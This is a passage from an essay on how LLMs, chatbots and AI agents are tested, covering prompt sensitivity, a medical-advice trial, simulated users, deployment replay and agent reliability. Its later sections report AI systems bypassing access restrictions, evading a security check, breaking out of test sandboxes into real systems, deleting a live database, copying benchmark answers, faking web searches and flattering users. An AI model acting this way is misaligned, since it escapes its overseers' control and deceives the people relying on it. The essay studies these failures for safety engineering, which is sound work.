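Those models are long out of date. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and Zhou (2025) reworded instructions as bullet points and gave them to 15 newer models, which kept 95.1% of their original score on average. Three small models kept between 86% and 92%, GPT-4.1 kept 98%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. This is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures, because it measures the average effect of one rewording and they measure the gap between the best and worst of many. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, concludes that later models are still sensitive to phrasing,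 and to things such as the output format a user asks for and the tools the model can use.

Spelling mistakes are easier to rank by severity than layouts are. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tests 11 models on seven types of change to the prompt. One type adds, drops, swaps or replaces letters in up to *k* randomly chosen words. Another adds extra spaces and capitals, and a third has GPT-5.4 replace exactly *k* words with synonyms. The number *k* serves as a level, like the salt concentration in the ignition coil test, and a team can set a bound on it.

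### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban and colleagues imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of their examples is a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready, and the last message mentions the melting. A model that answers before then will calculate three hours and later have to abandon that answer.

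Laban and colleagues split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. A cheap language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tested models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its score, and the far weaker Llama 3.1-8B kept 62.5%.

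Repeating the information helped only partly. These are average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks:

| How the model gets the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All at once, as bullet points | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with all earlier pieces repeated in each message | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with a full summary at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

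Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The team ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Splitting the instruction lowered scores on the good runs by only 16% but more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points. A developer therefore learns very little from a single test of a split request. The gap was still around 30 points when the team set the randomness in the models' output to zero.

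A user who gives out one fact at a time is a bit artificial, but a smaller experiment found the same problem when the instruction was split into just two pieces. The scoring was also lenient, because the model could try again after each message and the conversation ended once it answered correctly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They blame a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, not a lack of ability, and report a method that significantly reduces the loss. If they are right, developers may be able to fix much of the problem through system design.

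*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still finds the problem, whether or not the model can look up documents. One model's lead of 5.1 points disappeared once the information came in pieces. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests what happens when users clarify, reject or revise a request. Frontier models did worse than when they received an equivalent request in a single message, partly because they treated options the user had dropped as if they still applied.

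In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, and losses across all models ranged from 2 to 16 points. These look much smaller than the 2025 losses, but *ToolTurns* is a different test. Its automatic grader also lacks the evidence from earlier turns, so it may mark down some correct follow-up answers.

A team can list the number of turns as a noise factor and test conversations of two, five or ten turns. But it can't write the user's messages after the first in advance, because each depends on the model's previous answer and how the user reacts to it.

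### Chatbots as medical advisers to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how much this matters. The Oxford-led study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

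The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

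The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model with a participant: mentions one during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant: names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. No chatbot group chose the right course of action more than 44.2% of the time, and their results were not significantly different from the control group's. The models averaged 56.3% on the same task when they answered without users.

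Information was lost at two points. Some never reached the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message described only part of the problem, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also left about half or more of the model's correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

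The models also made mistakes. One gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and recommended the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The layout experiments measure the same sensitivity to wording, but much more is at stake here than a few points of accuracy.

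Standard tests would not have shown a developer how poorly users would do with the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the conditions in the users' scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

### Objections to the trial

One objection to the study is that the participants, who were paid £2.25, were not ill. Someone with a real headache may describe it more carefully, or may panic and describe it worse. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, for which an internet search works well, so chatbots may be more useful for rare ones.

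The scoring probably also exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. A response counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, so anyone who listed fewer conditions had fewer chances to be right. Participants may have understood more than they wrote down. The gap was much smaller for the choice of action, which matters more to a patient. On that measure, Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than its users did with it.

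The age of the models is a more serious objection. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users would benefit. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) offers some indirect evidence, from real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 after two follow-ups, while GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 was still better at the end, but its lead had shrunk by about half. (Follow-up questions may simply be harder, which would lower everyone's score.)

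Quoting the trial's percentages as the performance of a chatbot in 2026 would therefore be wrong. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the first gap, since doctors also have to draw out symptoms that patients don't think to mention. Only another trial with people can measure whether they then follow the advice.

### Why simulated users are too easy

Trials with people are slow, so developers often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Their choices of what to do also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a scenario with a model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The simulations did not show which scenarios people would find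 hard, because their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores.

A larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. In it, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers of an airline or an online shop, using the same 165 tasks and the same customer-service assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote very short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator gave the full name, email address and order number. The simulated patients in the Oxford study probably had a similar advantage, because a language model can identify the symptoms a doctor would want to know about.

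Making simulated users behave more like real ones is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to act more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained to imitate users also scored below the best general-purpose models.

The error in a simulated result varies with the difficulty of the task, so a team can't correct it by subtracting a fixed number of points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made an assistant look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the simulator alone moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators were also worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a team that relies on them would know least about customers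 who speak those dialects.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions of a system quickly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. But the people in their study were also paid to play a part, so even that check doesn't show how customers behave when the money or flight is their own.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

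OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on real users and still missed a serious problem. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI could see the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

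OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company makes before an update. Automatic tests cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mostly look for harm a malicious user could do, but also cover high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talk to the model to see whether anything seems wrong. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people using the old version.

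OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made this part of the release process. Similarly, the hospital teams left omitted doses off their lists even though these had already happened on their own wards.

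Sycophancy is an error state, so it would not appear among the noise factors on a P-diagram. OpenAI's A/B test took place under real conditions, like the production trials at the tile kiln, but it measured whether people liked the answers, whereas the kiln's engineers measured the tiles themselves. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval.

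OpenAI had tested better use of feedback, memory and fresher data separately, and each looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

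### New purposes and changing habits

The uses of a chatbot have no physical limit like the one on the rain a car will meet, which weather records give a good idea of. OpenAI acknowledges that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much even a year before. People found this use themselves, without the company designing a new product for it, and it turned flattery from an annoyance into a possible danger.

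People also change how they write as they get used to a model. Suppose that 10% of requests omit an important fact, and that a chatbot fails on 30% of those and on 2% of complete requests. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. A new version fails on only 20% of incomplete requests and 1% of complete ones. If people go on writing as before, the overall rate falls to 2.9%. But if they trust the new version more and omit an important fact from 30% of their requests, the rate rises to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%, even though the new version is better on both kinds of request.

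These numbers are invented, and habits could equally improve as people learn what a chatbot needs to know. In either case, a failure rate that a team measures with the old users' habits may not hold for long. This is the fifth way in which a list fails, where conditions respond to the system. (AI agents with tools add to it by changing files and websites as well as people's habits.)

### Replaying real conversations before a release

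A company with an existing chatbot has a good reply to all this. It doesn't need to list what people might ask, because it has records of what they did ask and can try the new model on those. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
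2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with automatic graders.
5. After the release, repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in seven (54%).

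Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Type of response | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

For harassment and emotional reliance, assuming no change would have given a better forecast than replay. Across all 20 categories, replay was no more accurate overall than that assumption, though it did better in eight of the 11 that changed most. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. OpenAI had also improved its method after GPT-5.4 came out, and it finalised these forecasts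 after the release but before looking at the results.

Williams and colleagues then checked whether the errors came from changes in what people wrote, by comparing the results of replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with those of replaying the previous model's. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the test setup and the real service. Without those, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This counts against an extreme version of the argument that usage has no bound, because people's conversations evidently didn't change drastically between releases. But all the models belonged to the same series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method will still work when a model gains substantially new abilities.

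Replay also looks less like a test, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. When GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

It might well have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because the flattery would have appeared in the new responses, but somebody would still have had to look for it. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is meant to find such faults. The researchers did find calculator hacking when they applied the search to an earlier release, but that is only one success, and the fault was fairly common.

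A replay also stops after one response, so it doesn't show what the person would have written next. A silent trial of a sepsis model has the same weakness. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, perhaps because of how simulated users behave.

The sample also excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and Temporary Chats, which some people may choose for sensitive subjects. Finding responses too rare to turn up in a million conversations requires other methods. The first chatbot for a new purpose has no earlier conversations to replay.

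OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company has started using replay alongside its other safety checks. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, companies usually can't share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Although the WildChat conversations were at least two years old, that is accurate enough for independent researchers to make rough checks.

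### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to take measures against them. Article 3 defines such misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must evaluate and address these risks before release and throughout the system's life, taking account of any further risks found in data collected after release.

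Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. A system for deciding which emergency patients to treat first is on the Act's high-risk list. A general assistant that people happen to ask about a severe headache probably isn't high-risk for that reason alone, although separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse may therefore not apply to cases like those in the Oxford trial, where ordinary people asked general-purpose chatbots medical questions.

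## AI agents whose own actions change the conditions they meet

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, such as rebooking a flight or repairing a program. The situation it meets next depends partly on its last action. If it edits the wrong file or emails the wrong customer, it has to carry on from there. By contrast, how well a car's software detects pedestrians doesn't affect whether dirt lands on the car's camera.

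If each action can lead to any of ten situations, an agent can take 100 paths in two steps and 10ⁿ in n steps, so a ten-step task has 10 billion. Testing them at one per second would take about 317 years, compared with two and a half years for the 80.6 million combinations of camera faults. Each further step also multiplies the number of paths by ten, while the number of camera fault combinations doesn't depend on how far the car drives.

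The problem may be smaller than the count suggests. If an agent's chance of success depended only on its current situation and not on how it got there, a team could test the ten situations at each of the ten steps separately, with only 100 tests.

An agent's earlier actions do seem to affect how well it performs later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which agents repeat or build on their own earlier mistakes. In one run, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that assume something about the system, such as which folder they are working in, and never check it, so their later steps can look reasonable and still be wrong.

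*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes from failed runs on software engineering and computer-use tasks. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in about one run in seven. The rate is probably higher for agents in general, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent caught its mistake and then succeeded. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the final step looked correct by itself, so a tester who checks only the last step will miss most failures.

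Agents succeed at long tasks much more often if they catch their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and any uncaught mistake ruins the task. Over 100 steps, it succeeds 37% of the time if it catches none, 61% if it catches half and 90% if it catches nine in ten.

### Reliability tests for agents

Researchers still list conditions for agents and vary them, much as the gear engineers did with their outer array. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The team dropped another 24 airline tasks that contained errors.

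Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then varied three noise factors: the wording of the instructions, faults in the tools, and the format of data and tool interfaces (2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00, for example). Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

Consistency covers whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. For outcomes, the formula is:

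consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results are also consistent. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

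They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The team's live leaderboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives these scores for the least and most accurate agents:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
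| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Reliability has improved less than accuracy, but whether the improvement is small depends on the scale used. The most accurate agent's failure rate is about three quarters lower, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is about half as large. Most of the reliability gain is in predictability. Robustness had little room to improve, and consistency barely changed even though it had plenty of room. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

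The most accurate agent was also barely better than chance at predicting which tasks it would fail. Its AUC on the leaderboard was 0.54, where 0.5 is random guessing, as in the sepsis studies. The least accurate agent scored 0.57. A team therefore can't rely on such an agent to hand over difficult tasks in the way that a driverless car can refuse a trip in heavy rain.

### Two very different results for tool faults

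Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults, and Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that models handle real technical failures well but do worse when instructions are reworded. The fault test may have been mild. It triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the tests followed the pseudocode, the agent encountered a fault in only about 2.1% of its calls, and a task with ten calls had a 19% chance of containing at least one.

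In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test and got a very different result. They studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To build their list of faults, they used a language model to sort 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects. The model found 14,829 failures, about 70% of which were explicit error messages. The rest included wrong values, unusable data, delays and tools that never responded.

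The team injected faults in those proportions into 25 tasks, using two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and three different agent programs. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no more of its score than the smaller one.

The main difference between the two studies is how long a fault lasts. In the MCP study, 91% of the listed faults were permanent, meaning that the tool failed on every matching call. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that public bug reports contain too many permanent faults, because people are more likely to report a problem that keeps coming back. The fall in scores also isn't purely due to poor robustness, because if the only tool with the data is permanently broken, even a perfect agent can do no better than admit that it can't finish. "Tool failure" is one line on a P-diagram, but its effect ranges from almost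 nothing to a loss of more than half the score, depending on its level.

Subtle failures may be worse than obvious ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes one tool response at a time and keeps the others the same. Across five agent setups, the main weakness was wrong data with no sign of an error. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds disturbances from both users and tools to existing tests, and finds no strong correlation between a model's reasoning ability and its robustness to this noise.

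### When the agent changes its own test

An agent's actions partly determine which test conditions it meets, whereas in the gear experiment the engineers decided which way up each gear lay. In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues set up with faults, no fault occurred, and in at least 17 of those the agent had not called a tool. Leaving out the 55 runs increases the fall in the score from 60% to 67%.

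*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. In one of its tests, an agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation, and the system reports success but changes nothing. One agent looks up the reservation before confirming the change to the customer, another looks only afterwards, and a third never looks. All three face the same injected fault, but only the first has evidence of it before confirming the change.

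He et al. ran 1,191 such tests with five agent setups. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs, so it would be wrong to report that agents "ignored the evidence" in all 44. The other 27 runs still count against the agents, because failing to check before acting is also a weakness.

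Agents can also act in ways the testers never considered. The Princeton team had listed faults, formats and rewordings, but not agents using a browser to look up the answers. It found that many agents had gone straight to copies of the GAIA answers on the web, and it has since blocked the common sources.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that their scores are not failure rates. Classical reliability engineering requires a profile of how often a system faces each demand, but an agent can encounter web pages, tools and instructions "never enumerated at design time". The researchers present their measurements as a first step towards such a profile. This is reasonable because a team can at least use them to compare two agents under the same listed conditions.

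### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, staff told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to publish them. The model bypassed restrictions on outside access and published the results. As in the Waymo school bus case, two ordinary instructions conflicted and the system followed the wrong one.

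This was possible because the model kept trying where earlier models had given up. Those models had stopped at the same restrictions, so their tests contained nothing about what happens after an agent gets past them. If a team compiles its list of conditions from an older model's behaviour, the list covers only what that model met before it stopped trying, and a more capable model can go further.

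Another problem was that OpenAI's controls judged actions one at a time. In a second case, the model avoided a security check through steps that could each look acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. The company also wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better on long tasks.

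OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI developed the safeguards from the same experience, so the replay shows little about new kinds of failure. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and it has restored only limited access.

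### The boundary that Anthropic assumed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different failure. The company was testing how well its models could break into fictional computer systems. It told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

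Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations. The first incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

The most important bound on these tests was no access to the internet. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it normally adds to released models in order to measure their full abilities, and it notes that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. But the bound existed only as a sentence in the instructions, and neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began.

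The false statement probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The three models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that they were, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model eventually stopped. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That was its own assessment, and when it published the post it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

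### Limiting what an agent can do

A team that can't list everything an agent may meet can instead limit what the agent can reach and do. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must not refund more than $500 without a supervisor. A small program between the agent and the payment system could enforce this rule, and the program is simple enough to test thoroughly even though the agent isn't.

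The program has to enforce the limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the assistant had been using an account without permission to delete, the deletion would have failed, whatever events led up to the attempt.

Limits on single actions aren't enough either. An agent could issue 100 mistaken refunds of $499 and lose $49,900 without breaking the $500 rule. Capping total refunds at $5,000 a day would limit the daily loss to that amount, whichever of the 10 billion paths the agent took.

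The cap also limits useful work. Suppose the airline owes 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $200 each. The agent can pay about 25 of them before it reaches $5,000, and staff have to handle the other 975. Raising the cap to $200,000 lets the agent pay them all, but also lets it lose $200,000 on mistaken refunds, because the cap applies to correct and mistaken refunds alike. Requiring each refund to match a recorded payment would separate them better, but the team would then have to list what a legitimate refund looks like, including the exceptions.

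Making actions reversible, where possible, reduces an agent's usefulness less. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's working memory and its environment as it works, so that after a mistake the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This improved success rates on long engineering tasks, but it works only inside an environment that the team controls. For example, when OpenAI's model published its results, the company quickly withdrew them, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

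A team can require a person to approve any action that can't be undone, but this takes time and may become a formality if nearly every request is harmless. Monitors have a similar drawback. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often, though the company doesn't publish how many interruptions were unnecessary.

An AI agent can cause harm without any special permission. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A spending limit would not have prevented the harm, because the chatbot had only answered a question.

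A team that limits an agent's actions therefore relies on a different assumption, that the limits are really in place and that nothing harmful can happen within them. Checking that the limits are in place is much easier than checking a list of everything the agent may meet. The team can count the accounts and tools it has provided and try to reach the internet from the test machine before each run. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind could have prevented its incidents.

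A boundary that holds today may fail against a stronger agent. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a weakness that earlier models had not found. In the case that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike a passive condition such as rain, a persistent agent may keep testing its limits for hours. A team therefore has to test the boundary again with each new model and needs a way to stop the agent if the boundary fails.

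## Estimating the failures that no list contains

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm from conditions nobody listed, but the team still doesn't know how often those conditions will occur. It can try to estimate their frequency from a sample of use, without identifying each condition. Insurers do something similar when they price fire cover from the number of past fires instead of listing every way a fire can start. With a sample of real use, the team also doesn't need the inequality for the remainder, because the sample counts failures both inside and outside the listed region.

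### No failures in n trials

Suppose a chatbot answers 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. In general, a run of n successes has a 5% chance when:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For the chatbot, this limit is 0.1%, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

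Even after many tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate can allow many failures in a heavily used service. After a million such tests, the limit is still about three per million, so a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day.

Driving has the same problem. According to RAND, a US research organisation, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013. That is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

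### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

A team can't tell from a failure rate whether fixing the failures it has seen will help. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon explains why with two imaginary worlds. In this version of his example, the product in each world starts with one surprise per 10,000 uses, and the team fixes every kind of surprise that turns up in a million uses.

If each kind of failure occurs with probability q per use, the chance that a given kind never appears in n uses is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq). On average, the same fraction of the original surprise rate remains after the kinds that did appear are fixed.

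| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once per 100,000 uses | Once per 100 million uses |
| Surprises in a million uses | About 100 | About 100 |
| Average appearances of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of the rate that remains | e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005% | e^(−0.01), or 99% |
| Surprise rate after the fixes | One per 220 million uses | One per 10,100 uses |

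*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives an example in which self-driving cars meet one surprise per million miles and are tested for a billion miles, so the team sees about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 equally likely kinds of surprise, the team sees each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000, it sees only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles, a change customers won't notice.

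Real products probably have both common and rare kinds of surprise. If five common kinds cause half the surprises and 5,000 rare kinds cause the rest, fixing everything seen in a million uses improves the rate to one surprise per 20,200 uses. Testing for ten million uses costs ten times as much but only improves the rate to one per 22,100. Koopman calls this a ceiling, and concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that vehicles will also need a way to notice when they are facing a surprise.

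In 2018 Koopman still put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the term for a world in which very many kinds of rare case add up to a large share of the risk. He is more certain in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He argues there that carmakers have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many rare cases to catch them all, and that they effectively admit this by relying on remote workers. He thinks that catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. He bases these views on experience and has not measured the tail.

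The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. One fix could cover several kinds, for example if retraining a car on yellow raincoats also helped it with yellow umbrellas. If each fix covered 1,000 related kinds, the second world would behave like the first. But some fixes don't work, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Before it fixes anything, the team can already see which world it is in. In the first, its 100 or so surprises belong to ten kinds, each seen about ten times. In the second, they belong to nearly 100 kinds, almost all seen once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published and credited largely to Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

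chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

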